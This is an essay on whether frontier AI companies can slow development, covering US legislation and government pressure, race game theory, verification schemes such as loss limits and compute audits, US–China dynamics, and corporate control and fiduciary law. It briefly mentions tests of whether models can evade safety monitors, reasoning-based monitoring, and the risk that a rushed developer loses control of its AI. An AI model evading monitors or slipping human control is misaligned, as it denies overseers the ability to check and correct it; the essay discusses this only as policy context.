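Warner had asked for unanimous consent, which passes a bill without a vote if no senator objects, so Cruz's objection does not show that a majority opposed the bill. Senators often make such requests knowing that someone will object, because they want the objection on record. Earlier that month, an objection had also blocked the AI Emergency Button Act of John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). In a newspaper article on the day of the lunch, another Republican, Josh Hawley of Missouri, called for mandatory testing. Warner said he would keep trying (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026).

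Amodei asked for rules and was refused, then accepted the weakest version on offer. He had publicly asked for a law, but Trump ruled out "guardrails" on the morning of the lunch, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, who was also there, would not commit to any legislation. Amodei told reporters that what he signed was only "a start". Huang and Zuckerberg were not refused anything, because they had not asked for binding limits.

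Trump was five weeks from an election, most voters wanted AI to slow down, and his party was taking the blame for data centres, so the signatures and a photograph with the worried executives helped him. Basu reported that Sacks immediately presented the accord as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Amodei, Musk and OpenAI had all said they wanted time for safety to catch up, and together they could have made their signatures conditional on support for a bill. The lunch was private, so one of them may have tried. If nobody did, they gave the President something he needed and got nothing binding in return.

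Since then, the public has also had little chance to check the government's side. In June Trump ordered a voluntary framework for testing models before release. It was still secret in October, when Democrats pressed the White House to publish it (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). PBS News reported in November that officials had asked staff at the Commerce Department's AI standards centre, which is supposed to be independent, to report informally to the White House (*Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026).

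### When the government overrules an owner

Washington is reluctant to pass a safety law, but it is willing to interfere with AI companies. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic could not restore until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

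The government can already do much of what Warner's bill would allow, and has done it. A law would give companies standards to meet in advance and a court to appeal to, whereas officials now make the decision. An administration that likes to bargain may well prefer the present arrangement. One government order kept two of the world's most advanced models off the market for 19 days, which counts against the claim that nobody can slow AI down.

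Anthropic had already had a more serious dispute with the Pentagon, whose contract with the company did not allow it to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Amodei refused. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that normally applies to suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same night. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California blocked the measures in March while the case continued, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel supply-chain-risk designation.

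The dispute shows that an owner can defy the government, and how much he risks by doing so. Amodei kept his two conditions, and seven months later he was at lunch with the President. The dispute may also help explain why he signed the accord, since the government had punished his company twice in a year and given it reason to be agreeable.

Musk's quarrel with Trump is the best evidence of what a donor can and cannot buy. Days after leaving DOGE, Musk called the President's budget bill a "disgusting abomination". The bill added trillions to the national debt and ended tax credits for buyers of electric cars. On 5 June 2025 Musk wrote that Trump would have lost the election without him, and Trump threatened to cancel government contracts with Musk's companies. Tesla lost about $150 billion in market value that day. Musk said he would retire the spacecraft that carries NASA's astronauts, but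 withdrew the threat within hours. Congress still passed the bill, and Trump signed it on 4 July.

Elon Musk, the largest donor of the 2024 election, had failed to change the law he cared about most. But Trump did not carry out his threat. Officials reviewed SpaceX's contracts after the quarrel and concluded, according to the Wall Street Journal, that the Pentagon and NASA could not do without most of them.

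## Competition between companies and countries

Leaders of frontier AI companies usually cite their rivals when they explain why they don't slow down. Even if every leader hopes the whole industry will slow down, they may all still speed up, because what a company gains by slowing down depends on what its rivals do.

### Two games that look alike

Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, has two simple models of this problem. Suppose companies A and B each choose whether to race or slow down without knowing the other's choice. The numbers below are how much each company values each outcome, counting profit, safety and anything else it cares about. A's number comes first.

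These are the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. A does better by racing either way, and so does B. They both race and get 2 each, though both would prefer the 3 they would get if both slowed. A promise from B doesn't help, because A would race even if B were certain to slow. They need something that changes the payoffs, such as a fine for racing.

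The assurance game, also called a stag hunt, has slightly different payoffs:

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here each company would rather slow down with its rival than race ahead alone, perhaps because it fears losing control of what it builds. A's best choice is now to do whatever it expects B to do. Let p be the probability A assigns to B slowing. On average A gets 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p by slowing and 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p by racing. Slowing is better if 1 + 3p is greater than 2 + p, that is, if p is greater than one half.

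Racing may also bring a private reward, b, such as investors' approval or the prestige of being first. Racing is then worth 2 + p + b, and the threshold for p rises to (1 + b)/2. If b is 0.6, A should slow only if it is more than 80 per cent confident that B will. Once b reaches 1, A has no reason to slow even if it is certain that B will, and above 1 the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A penalty for racing lowers the threshold. With no private reward, a fine worth 0.6 would lower it to 0.2.

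Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* uses the better-known name for the companies' situation, as does Martin, who explains that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down "without some assurance" that the other would not take advantage. But assurance is useless in a prisoner's dilemma, because each company does better by racing even if the other slows down. A leader who says "I would slow if others did" is describing the assurance game, in which the companies lack trust and a way to check on each other. He may be wrong about his own company if b is larger than he admits.

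The difference between the assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma matters most when one company can move first. In the assurance game, if B sees that A has slowed, B gets 4 by slowing too and only 3 by racing, so A can safely slow first. In the prisoner's dilemma, B would get 4 by racing and leave A with 1. The claim that a leader can achieve nothing by slowing alone is therefore true in the prisoner's dilemma but false in the assurance game, provided that B can see what A has done and responds before A has lost much. The companies' essays don't reveal their real payoffs, but one company would lose fairly little by delaying briefly to see how the others respond.

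Trust is harder with more rivals. There are at least five frontier companies, so each leader has at least four rivals to worry about. If one company racing is enough to spoil the slowdown, and four rivals decide independently, a leader must be 84 per cent confident in each to be 50 per cent confident in all of them. With b at 0.6, the confidence needed in each rises to about 95 per cent. This calculation is too pessimistic, because rivals watch one another and are likely to slow or race together, and a company far behind does less harm by racing.

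Companies also make this choice again with every new model, and repetition can make cooperation worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma, as Robert Axelrod showed in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). Suppose a company that cheats gets 4 once, but its rival then races for ever, so both get 2 a round instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating. With these numbers, keeping the bargain is at least as good as cheating if the chance of another round is always at least one half. A leader who thinks the first company to automate AI research will win permanently doesn't expect many more rounds, so he has less reason to keep the bargain.

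### When caution costs speed

The danger is fixed in the tables, but a company can make its AI more or less dangerous by deciding how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams gain speed by giving up safety.

Each of n teams has a level of capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

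The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning, rather than losing to an equally careful rival, is worth s × e. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases that the team would have won anyway. These effects balance when s = µ/(en). If that number is above 1, teams choose complete safety. So teams are more careful when skill counts for more (a high µ), when they mind losing less (a low e), and when there are fewer of them.

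The formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is at its maximum of 1 and µ is 2, which means the range of skill is twice as wide as the range of safety.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams make the race more dangerous in this model, although the effect can reverse when teams know only their own capability and µ is high enough. In that case only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team rarely wins in a large field. Reducing enmity always lowers the risk. With five fully informed teams, halving enmity lowers it from 67 to 45 per cent.

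More surprisingly, information is harmful. When everyone knows the ranking, the leading team's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by e, up to complete safety. A team that knows it is barely ahead therefore takes almost no precautions, whereas a team that knows nothing can't cut its precautions in response to a close race.

These percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes a single race with a single winner, and it assumes that every team agrees about how much danger a given shortcut adds, whereas Amodei and Huang disagree about this. It also leaves out governments and agreements. Armstrong and colleagues point out that teams that trusted each other could agree to act more safely than they do at the model's equilibrium, but that secrecy, which reduces risk in the model, makes that trust harder to build.

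A newer model applies the same reasoning to states. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the beliefs usually used to justify a race with China make racing a bad idea. Those beliefs are that superintelligent AI would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. A state that saw its rival about to gain such an advantage might attack first, and a hurried winner might lose control of its own system. The paper concludes that the United States and China face a "trust dilemma", another name for the assurance game. This conclusion depends on governments taking these dangers seriously, since a government that thinks loss of control very unlikely could still prefer to race while its rival holds back.

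Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, model how AI capabilities would develop under different slowdown schemes, without modelling strategy. Their main worry is "overhang". If companies agree to cap what they train but continue their research, they accumulate improvements that they aren't using. A company that then breaks the cap can catch up quickly and perhaps return to something close to the original trend. The longer the others keep to the cap, the more a company gains by breaking it. Larsen and colleagues still favour a cap, because the delay is valuable in itself and companies could lift the cap gradually or limit the research as well. The overhang is also smaller if the cap lets companies keep improving their models in other ways, because they then accumulate fewer unused improvements.

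### What a lead is worth

Slowing down is easier for a company that is ahead. A company three months ahead of its nearest rival can stop for about three months before the rival catches up, or continue at half speed for about six. Either way it gives up three months of progress, so the size of its lead limits how much it can delay, whether all at once or gradually.

Anthropic's six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. Its 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research uses much less. The law Amodei proposes would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. That wait could use up the whole lead, although it would delay only one use of the model. It makes sense that he would accept the longer wait only if his rivals had to accept it too.

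A company with a lead also needs less trust before it slows down. Suppose the lead raises its payoff for slowing alone in the assurance game from 1 to 1.5. It should then slow if p is above one third, rather than one half. So "we can't slow down alone" is a better argument from a company that is behind, but a slowdown by that company does little to slow progress at the frontier.

Outsiders can measure these leads only roughly, even the few months that Amodei estimates between American companies, because the best models are often unreleased. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes an Anthropic chart with three internal models from August, September and November, the last well ahead of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model. OpenAI has also disclosed an unreleased model from November. A leader who knows only his rivals' public releases may have a much smaller lead than he thinks,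 and a cautious leader will assume so.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The performance of the Chinese model Kimi K3 that summer suggests that the gap between public models was fairly small at the time. Unreleased American models make the true gap longer, unless Chinese companies are also holding models back.

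If seven months is about right, American companies acting together could give up about seven months of progress before a Chinese company took the lead. That is more than any of them could give up alone, but less than the extra year or two Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk. Seven months also covers more progress than it used to. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the top score on its capabilities index had risen almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, and dated the change to April 2024.

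These calculations assume that the followers' speed does not depend on the leader. In practice, followers learn from the leader's products and published research, and Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If so, when the leader slows down, the followers also slow a little, and the lead lasts longer than calculated.

### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

The Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors, but a company may still decide to slow down after seeing a rival do so. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that parallel behaviour without an agreement is legal. But an agreement need not be written down, and lawyers can try to infer one from public statements.

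Nine days after Amodei's essay and his rivals' replies, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a claim that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paid subscribers. Agreeing with someone on X is weak evidence of a conspiracy, especially when the companies kept releasing models. But even a weak lawsuit is expensive to defend, and a plaintiff who wins an antitrust case collects triple damages.

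Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported in October that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown. By "moat-digging", the administration meant building defences against competitors. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, had already doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more safety regulation and permission to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

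Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable but proves little. A company that only wanted to protect its position might ask for both an exemption and a law, but someone who sincerely wanted a slowdown would also ask for both, since an exemption might arrive sooner and a law would bind everyone.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts in November whether cooperation on safety needs an antitrust exemption. Most rejected a full exemption as unnecessary but wanted guidance from the agencies, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a plan. They thought courts could judge safety cooperation under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's effects on competition. One objected that the 1978 *Professional Engineers* decision arguably prevents courts from weighing safety benefits against a loss of competition.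 Another warned that industries have a long history of agreeing on anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

Guidance would help less than it might seem, because a Justice Department letter does not bind private plaintiffs like those who sued in September. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. He is probably right about shared tests and incident reports, but a promise to withhold better products from customers is much harder to defend.

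In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law allows competitors to lobby together for legislation, even if it would restrict competition. If Congress then set a limit, each company would be obeying the law and would need no agreement with the others. Antitrust law is therefore a good reason for Altman and Amodei not to agree privately on a training schedule, but it doesn't prevent them from jointly asking the Senate for one.

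### How to tell whether a rival has slowed

Companies can trust each other more easily when they can check on each other. A slowdown is hard to check because the work takes place on private computers, and a company can improve its models without releasing anything.

On 22 November Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining loss figures and suggested "common limits" on loss that developers would commit not to cross until they could understand and monitor their models better. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, so lower is better. Perplexity expresses the same thing on another scale. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting further transformative capabilities when the logarithm of perplexity falls to about 0.68 to 0.7. Pachocki's example of a milestone that would justify going further is a successor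 to the current practice of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and published the company's own loss curve in return. He welcomed the idea of shared measures but argued that loss alone would be a poor limit because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks and are rewarded for doing them well.

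A limit on loss would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical losses, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit on loss could also encourage companies to do less pretraining and more reinforcement learning, which may be less safe.

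Kaplan would instead combine three measures: a score for the finished model's capabilities, tests of whether it can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Evaluators working inside the companies would check the results. The three measures cover more of what makes a model dangerous than a single number does, but they also give companies more to argue about. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September, had already proposed tracking how much research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power.

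A company could also cheat. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite, so it would never cross Pachocki's limit. An auditor would easily catch that trick but might miss a subtler one. Even without cheating, the figures are hard to compare, because Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different data and divide text into pieces of different sizes. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could solve that problem fairly easily by testing every model on the same data.

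Another approach is to check what companies do with their chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a scheme in which each company would log every job it runs, sort the jobs by whether they make AI more capable, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify. In the paper's example, a racing company uses 66 per cent of its computing power to improve capabilities. A company that is pacing itself uses 20 per cent for that purpose and 51 per cent to serve customers, so it can slow down without leaving its chips idle.

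Dean and Larsen admit that a determined cheat could defeat the basic version by labelling capability research as something else or renting chips elsewhere. With further checks, they think the error could be as low as about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all computing power, a company that declares 20 per cent could be using 26 per cent, nearly a third more than it admits. That would give it a considerable advantage over an honest rival, but a much smaller one than it would get by not slowing at all.

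Competition also limited the first serious attempt at outside verification, METR's assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on what Anthropic had removed.

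Anthropic's reason for removing the material is good if the material would help its rivals. But a rival that wants to know whether Anthropic has slowed then has to rely on METR's account. That can work if every company trusts METR and gives it the same access, just as it works for investors who rely on auditors without seeing a company's invoices.

In the race model, knowing more about rivals' capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous, whereas in the assurance game, knowing that a rival has slowed makes it safer. A good verification system would therefore give companies as much information as possible about each other's conduct and as little as possible about how close they are to being overtaken. Publishing loss curves instead reveals much about a company's capabilities and little about its conduct. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes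 Pachocki acknowledging that OpenAI's figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand".

### China

American companies could in principle settle all this under American law, but that law would not bind Chinese companies. This is why China is the reason most often given for refusing to slow down, and why a pact among American companies could last only about as long as their joint lead over Chinese companies.

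Whether the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game depends on what their governments fear most. Bessent's remark that nothing else matters if China pulls ahead implies that the American government is in a prisoner's dilemma. The Chinese government's preferences are harder to know. The 2026 talks produced some agreement, starting with September's hotline for AI incidents. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should stay under human control, as Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

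None of this slows either country down. Two governments in a prisoner's dilemma would also set up a hotline, just as enemies agree on rules for avoiding collisions at sea, so the talks don't show whether the two countries are in one. The talks are probably useful mainly because officials who have exchanged reports about small incidents have some basis for judging whether the other side tells the truth.

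The United States and China would both have to accept any real limit, and its design affects who gains. If nobody could train a model beyond a fixed level of capability, the United States would reach that level first and then lose its lead as China caught up. A limit on the speed of progress would preserve the American lead, so China would have to agree to stay behind. Each country therefore has a reason to prefer the limit that the other dislikes. The same disagreement could divide OpenAI and Anthropic from companies that are further behind.

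Checking compliance would be harder than it was for the Cold War treaties that Amodei cites. The United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile silos from satellites. Satellites can also photograph a large data centre, but the pictures don't show whether its chips are serving customers or training a new model. The size of a country's data centres is also a less reliable guide to how powerful its models could be than experts had assumed. Faisal reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is less than outsiders had estimated. A treaty that allowed only small training runs might still permit very powerful models.

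Amodei wants to negotiate with China while "holding the line on export controls". These aims partly conflict. In the race model, the controls lengthen the American lead, so caution puts that lead at less risk, but they may also increase enmity, which makes both sides less cautious. The usual defence of the controls is that China has more reason to bargain if it is behind and expects to stay there. But the controls also give China more reason to build its own chips, as Huang has repeatedly pointed out, and if it no longer needed American chips, the US would have less to offer in negotiations.

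### A race that leaders talk themselves into

In the assurance game, p is only a belief. If A expects B to race, A races. B sees this and races too, and both conclude that they were right. Leaders who keep announcing that nobody will slow down can therefore help cause the race they complain about.

In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". OpenAI was founded that December, and Anthropic and xAI came later. Each new company gave the others another rival to keep up with, and in the race model, extra teams usually increase the danger. Martin describes a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that if someone can invent a technology, someone eventually will.

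Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could do harm whether or not anyone was racing. A precedent is John F. Kennedy's 1960 presidential campaign, in which he claimed that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States. Satellite photographs soon showed that the Soviets had only a handful, but the United States still built about a thousand of its new Minuteman missiles during the decade, and the Soviet Union then built more of its own.

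Amodei's change of mind suggests that beliefs about what is possible can shift quickly. In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called the idea of substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". By September he was proposing a slowdown, citing faster progress and the attack on Hugging Face. These reasons make a slowdown more necessary, but they make it more feasible only if they also frighten his rivals. Within hours of his essay proposing the slowdown, three rivals said they broadly agreed. Either he had been too pessimistic about them in January, or they had been waiting for someone else to propose it first.

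Still, the race is real. Companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, and the Chinese competition is serious, as Kimi K3 showed. A leader who expects his rivals to continue shouldn't pretend otherwise, and if he is right, sounding more hopeful will not stop them. The remarks of 12 September changed what the leaders said about slowing down much more than what they did.

A leader who wanted to test his rivals could offer a specific delay, such as three months, if OpenAI, Google and SpaceX do the same and METR confirms it. Each rival would have to accept or refuse, which leaves little room for vague agreement. But such an offer is very close to the kind of bargain between competitors that the Sherman Act forbids. It would be safer to ask Congress to impose the same three-month delay on all of them. The four leaders who agreed in September could sign that request together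 without an antitrust exemption.

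## Investors and who controls the company

A leader who is willing to fall behind his rivals may still have to answer to his company's owners, whose approval is part of the private reward for racing. But at most frontier companies, outside investors hold too few votes to dismiss him.

### Ten votes a share

Shareholders elect a company's directors, and the directors hire and dismiss the chief executive. If every share has one vote, a founder who sells most of his stock loses control. Dual-class shares let him keep control by giving each of his shares more votes than other people's, usually ten.

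Suppose a company has 100 shares and its founder owns 13 of them, with ten votes each, while the other 87 have one vote each. The founder has 130 of the 217 votes, or about 60 per cent, so he can outvote all the other shareholders combined. In general, a founder with x per cent of the shares has 10x/(100 + 9x) of the votes, which is a majority when x is above about 9.1.

Zuckerberg's position at Meta is very close to this example. He held about 61 per cent of the votes, according to Meta's 2025 proxy statement, which the company sent to shareholders before their annual meeting.

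Meta's investors can't outvote Mark Zuckerberg, but they can sell their shares, and in 2022 many did. The shares lost almost two-thirds of their value that year, partly because Zuckerberg was spending more than $10 billion a year on virtual reality. In October Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter Capital owned Meta shares, published a letter asking him to cut staff costs by a fifth and limit virtual-reality spending to $5 billion a year. Two weeks later Zuckerberg laid off 11,000 people, 13 per cent of the workforce. But he kept the virtual-reality project he cared about, even though the division lost $13.7 billion in 2022 and $16.1 billion in 2023. He could also keep to an AI slowdown despite investors' objections, if he wanted one.

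Musk's control of SpaceX is even firmer. His Class B shares have ten votes each and elect a majority of the board on their own, according to SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it went public. So he would choose most of the directors even if other shareholders came to hold most of the votes. The company raised $75 billion when it listed in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Buying those shares gave investors no way to stop Musk from slowing xAI's work, or to make him slow it.

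Suing him would be hard too. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, and a 2025 Texas law lets listed companies block anyone with less than 3 per cent of the shares from suing on the company's behalf. A 3 per cent stake in SpaceX costs tens of billions of dollars.

Pichai runs Alphabet without this protection. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half of the votes, again through ten-vote shares. They could have him replaced for slowing AI development or for refusing to slow it. Brin, at least, seems unlikely to want a slowdown. In February 2025 he told Gemini staff that "the final race to A.G.I. is afoot" and recommended a 60-hour week, the New York Times reported.

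Hassabis has even less control than Pichai. After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, he and DeepMind's other leaders spent years asking for a separate legal structure, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021, according to the Wall Street Journal. Hassabis could argue for caution inside Alphabet but could not impose it on DeepMind's owners.

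Investors have mostly accepted these arrangements. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41 per cent of companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10 per cent over the previous 45 years. Dual-class technology companies also beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. These returns help explain why investors keep buying shares that give them almost no say, though they don't show that founder control improves returns, since founders of the most promising companies are best placed to demand it.

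### A foundation and a trust

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic wanted somebody other than investors to have the final say, and they chose different ways to arrange it.

Since a restructuring in October 2025, OpenAI's business has been a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation received about 26 per cent of it and Microsoft about 27 per cent. Employees and other investors held the rest. Despite its minority stake, the foundation alone appoints the directors of the business and can remove them at any time. When the new structure began, most directors, including Altman, sat on both boards.

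The attorneys general of California and Delaware had to approve the change, and two of the conditions they obtained concern safety. On questions of safety and security, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the foundation can also halt the release of a model. Both conditions help a chief executive who wants to be careful, and the committee could restrain one who doesn't. But halting releases would do less to slow research inside the company, where Pachocki expects models to speed up work on their successors.

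Anthropic's founders own about 10 per cent of the company and have pledged to give away 80 per cent of that, which would leave them with about 2 per cent. With ten votes per share, their portion of the vote would fall from 53 per cent to 17 per cent. They therefore created a single Class F share. It carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, however many other shares exist, but no right to profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out this arrangement. Lichtenberg quotes its warning that ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Amazon and Google, which have invested in Anthropic, hold mainly non-voting shares.

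Amodei and his six co-founders own the Class F share together, and most of the group must agree on how to vote it. If they can't, Lichtenberg explains, its votes divide in the same proportions as the public's votes, which would leave the decision to outside shareholders. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, rather than the founders as shareholders, has the power to elect most of Anthropic's board. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company. The four current trustees are Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. In principle, the directors they choose could dismiss Amodei for going too fast or too slowly.

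The trust has been weaker in practice. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board in early October, before the listing. The trust had the right to elect four of the seven directors, but one of its seats was empty, and the chief executive broke ties. Its three directors could not have outvoted the other three, who included Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. The trust agreement is also secret, so outsiders can't check how easily others could change or dissolve the trust.

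Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. Employees have their own class of shares, with votes on a few matters and no right to profits. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. The choice of trustees supports his view, though a former central banker may be better than an AI researcher at telling a successful chief executive to stop.

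| Company | Who could replace the leader for slowing down | Who inside could make him slow down | Stock market listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Nobody without Zuckerberg's votes | Nobody | Listed in 2012 |
| SpaceX | Nobody without Musk's votes | Nobody | Listed in June 2026 |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin, through the board | Page and Brin | Listed in 2004, as Google |
| OpenAI | The foundation, through the board | The foundation, whose safety committee can halt releases | Confidential filing in June 2026; Altman has ruled out listing that year |
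| Anthropic | A board mostly elected by the trust, unless founders and employees overrule the trust | The same board | Listed in November 2026 |

### Whether the law requires maximum profit

Executives generally have no legal duty to make as much money as possible, although many people believe they do. If they did, a chief executive who gave up profit for safety would be breaking the law, and shareholder votes would hardly matter.

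Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors owe a duty of care and a duty of loyalty to the company and its shareholders. Delaware's courts generally treat shareholders' long-term financial benefit as the goal but leave the choice of means almost entirely to the directors. Under the business judgment rule, which the state's Supreme Court set out in *Aronson v. Lewis* (1984), a court presumes that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. A shareholder who sues over a decision and cannot rebut that presumption will lose unless the decision had no rational business purpose.

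An Illinois case, *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), shows how little justification a court may require for a business decision. Philip Wrigley, president of the Chicago Cubs, refused to install lights for night baseball, though almost every other major-league team had them. A shareholder sued, arguing that the club was losing money because Wrigley thought baseball was a daytime sport and worried about the neighbourhood. The court dismissed the case. It could imagine business reasons for the decision, such as keeping the area around the stadium pleasant, and would not second-guess the directors without evidence of fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest.

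A chief executive who delays an AI model has better reasons than Wrigley did. An accident could bring lawsuits or drive away customers, and the government has already shown that it will take a model off the market. He can cite any of these risks and remain well within the rule.

The law is stricter when directors say openly that they don't care about shareholders' money. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the founders of the classified-advertising site Craigslist defended a measure against eBay, a minority shareholder, by saying they wanted to preserve the site's public-service culture. The Delaware court held that directors of a for-profit company may not adopt a policy that "specifically, clearly, and admittedly" seeks not to maximise its economic value. *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986) also requires directors who sell control of a company to try to get the best price, but neither case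 would require anyone to train an AI model sooner.

Scholars dispute how far the general duty goes. Lynn Stout argued in *The Shareholder Value Myth* (2012) that American law does not require directors to maximise shareholder value. Leo Strine, then chief justice of Delaware, replied to that school of thought in *The Dangers of Denial* (2015) that directors must treat shareholders' welfare as the end they pursue. The disagreement makes little difference to a delay for safety reasons, because Strine also accepts that the business judgment rule gives directors wide discretion over how to pursue that end.

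A more promising argument for caution is that most big investors hold shares in many companies, and an AI disaster would destroy the value of their other holdings. A company run to protect its shareholders' total wealth would therefore take less risk. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Delaware court rejected a similar argument by James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, about the harm that Meta's products did to the wider economy. The court held that directors owe their duties to people as investors in that particular company. Directors may consider wider damage if it could hurt the company, but shareholders can't sue them over losses to the rest of their portfolios.

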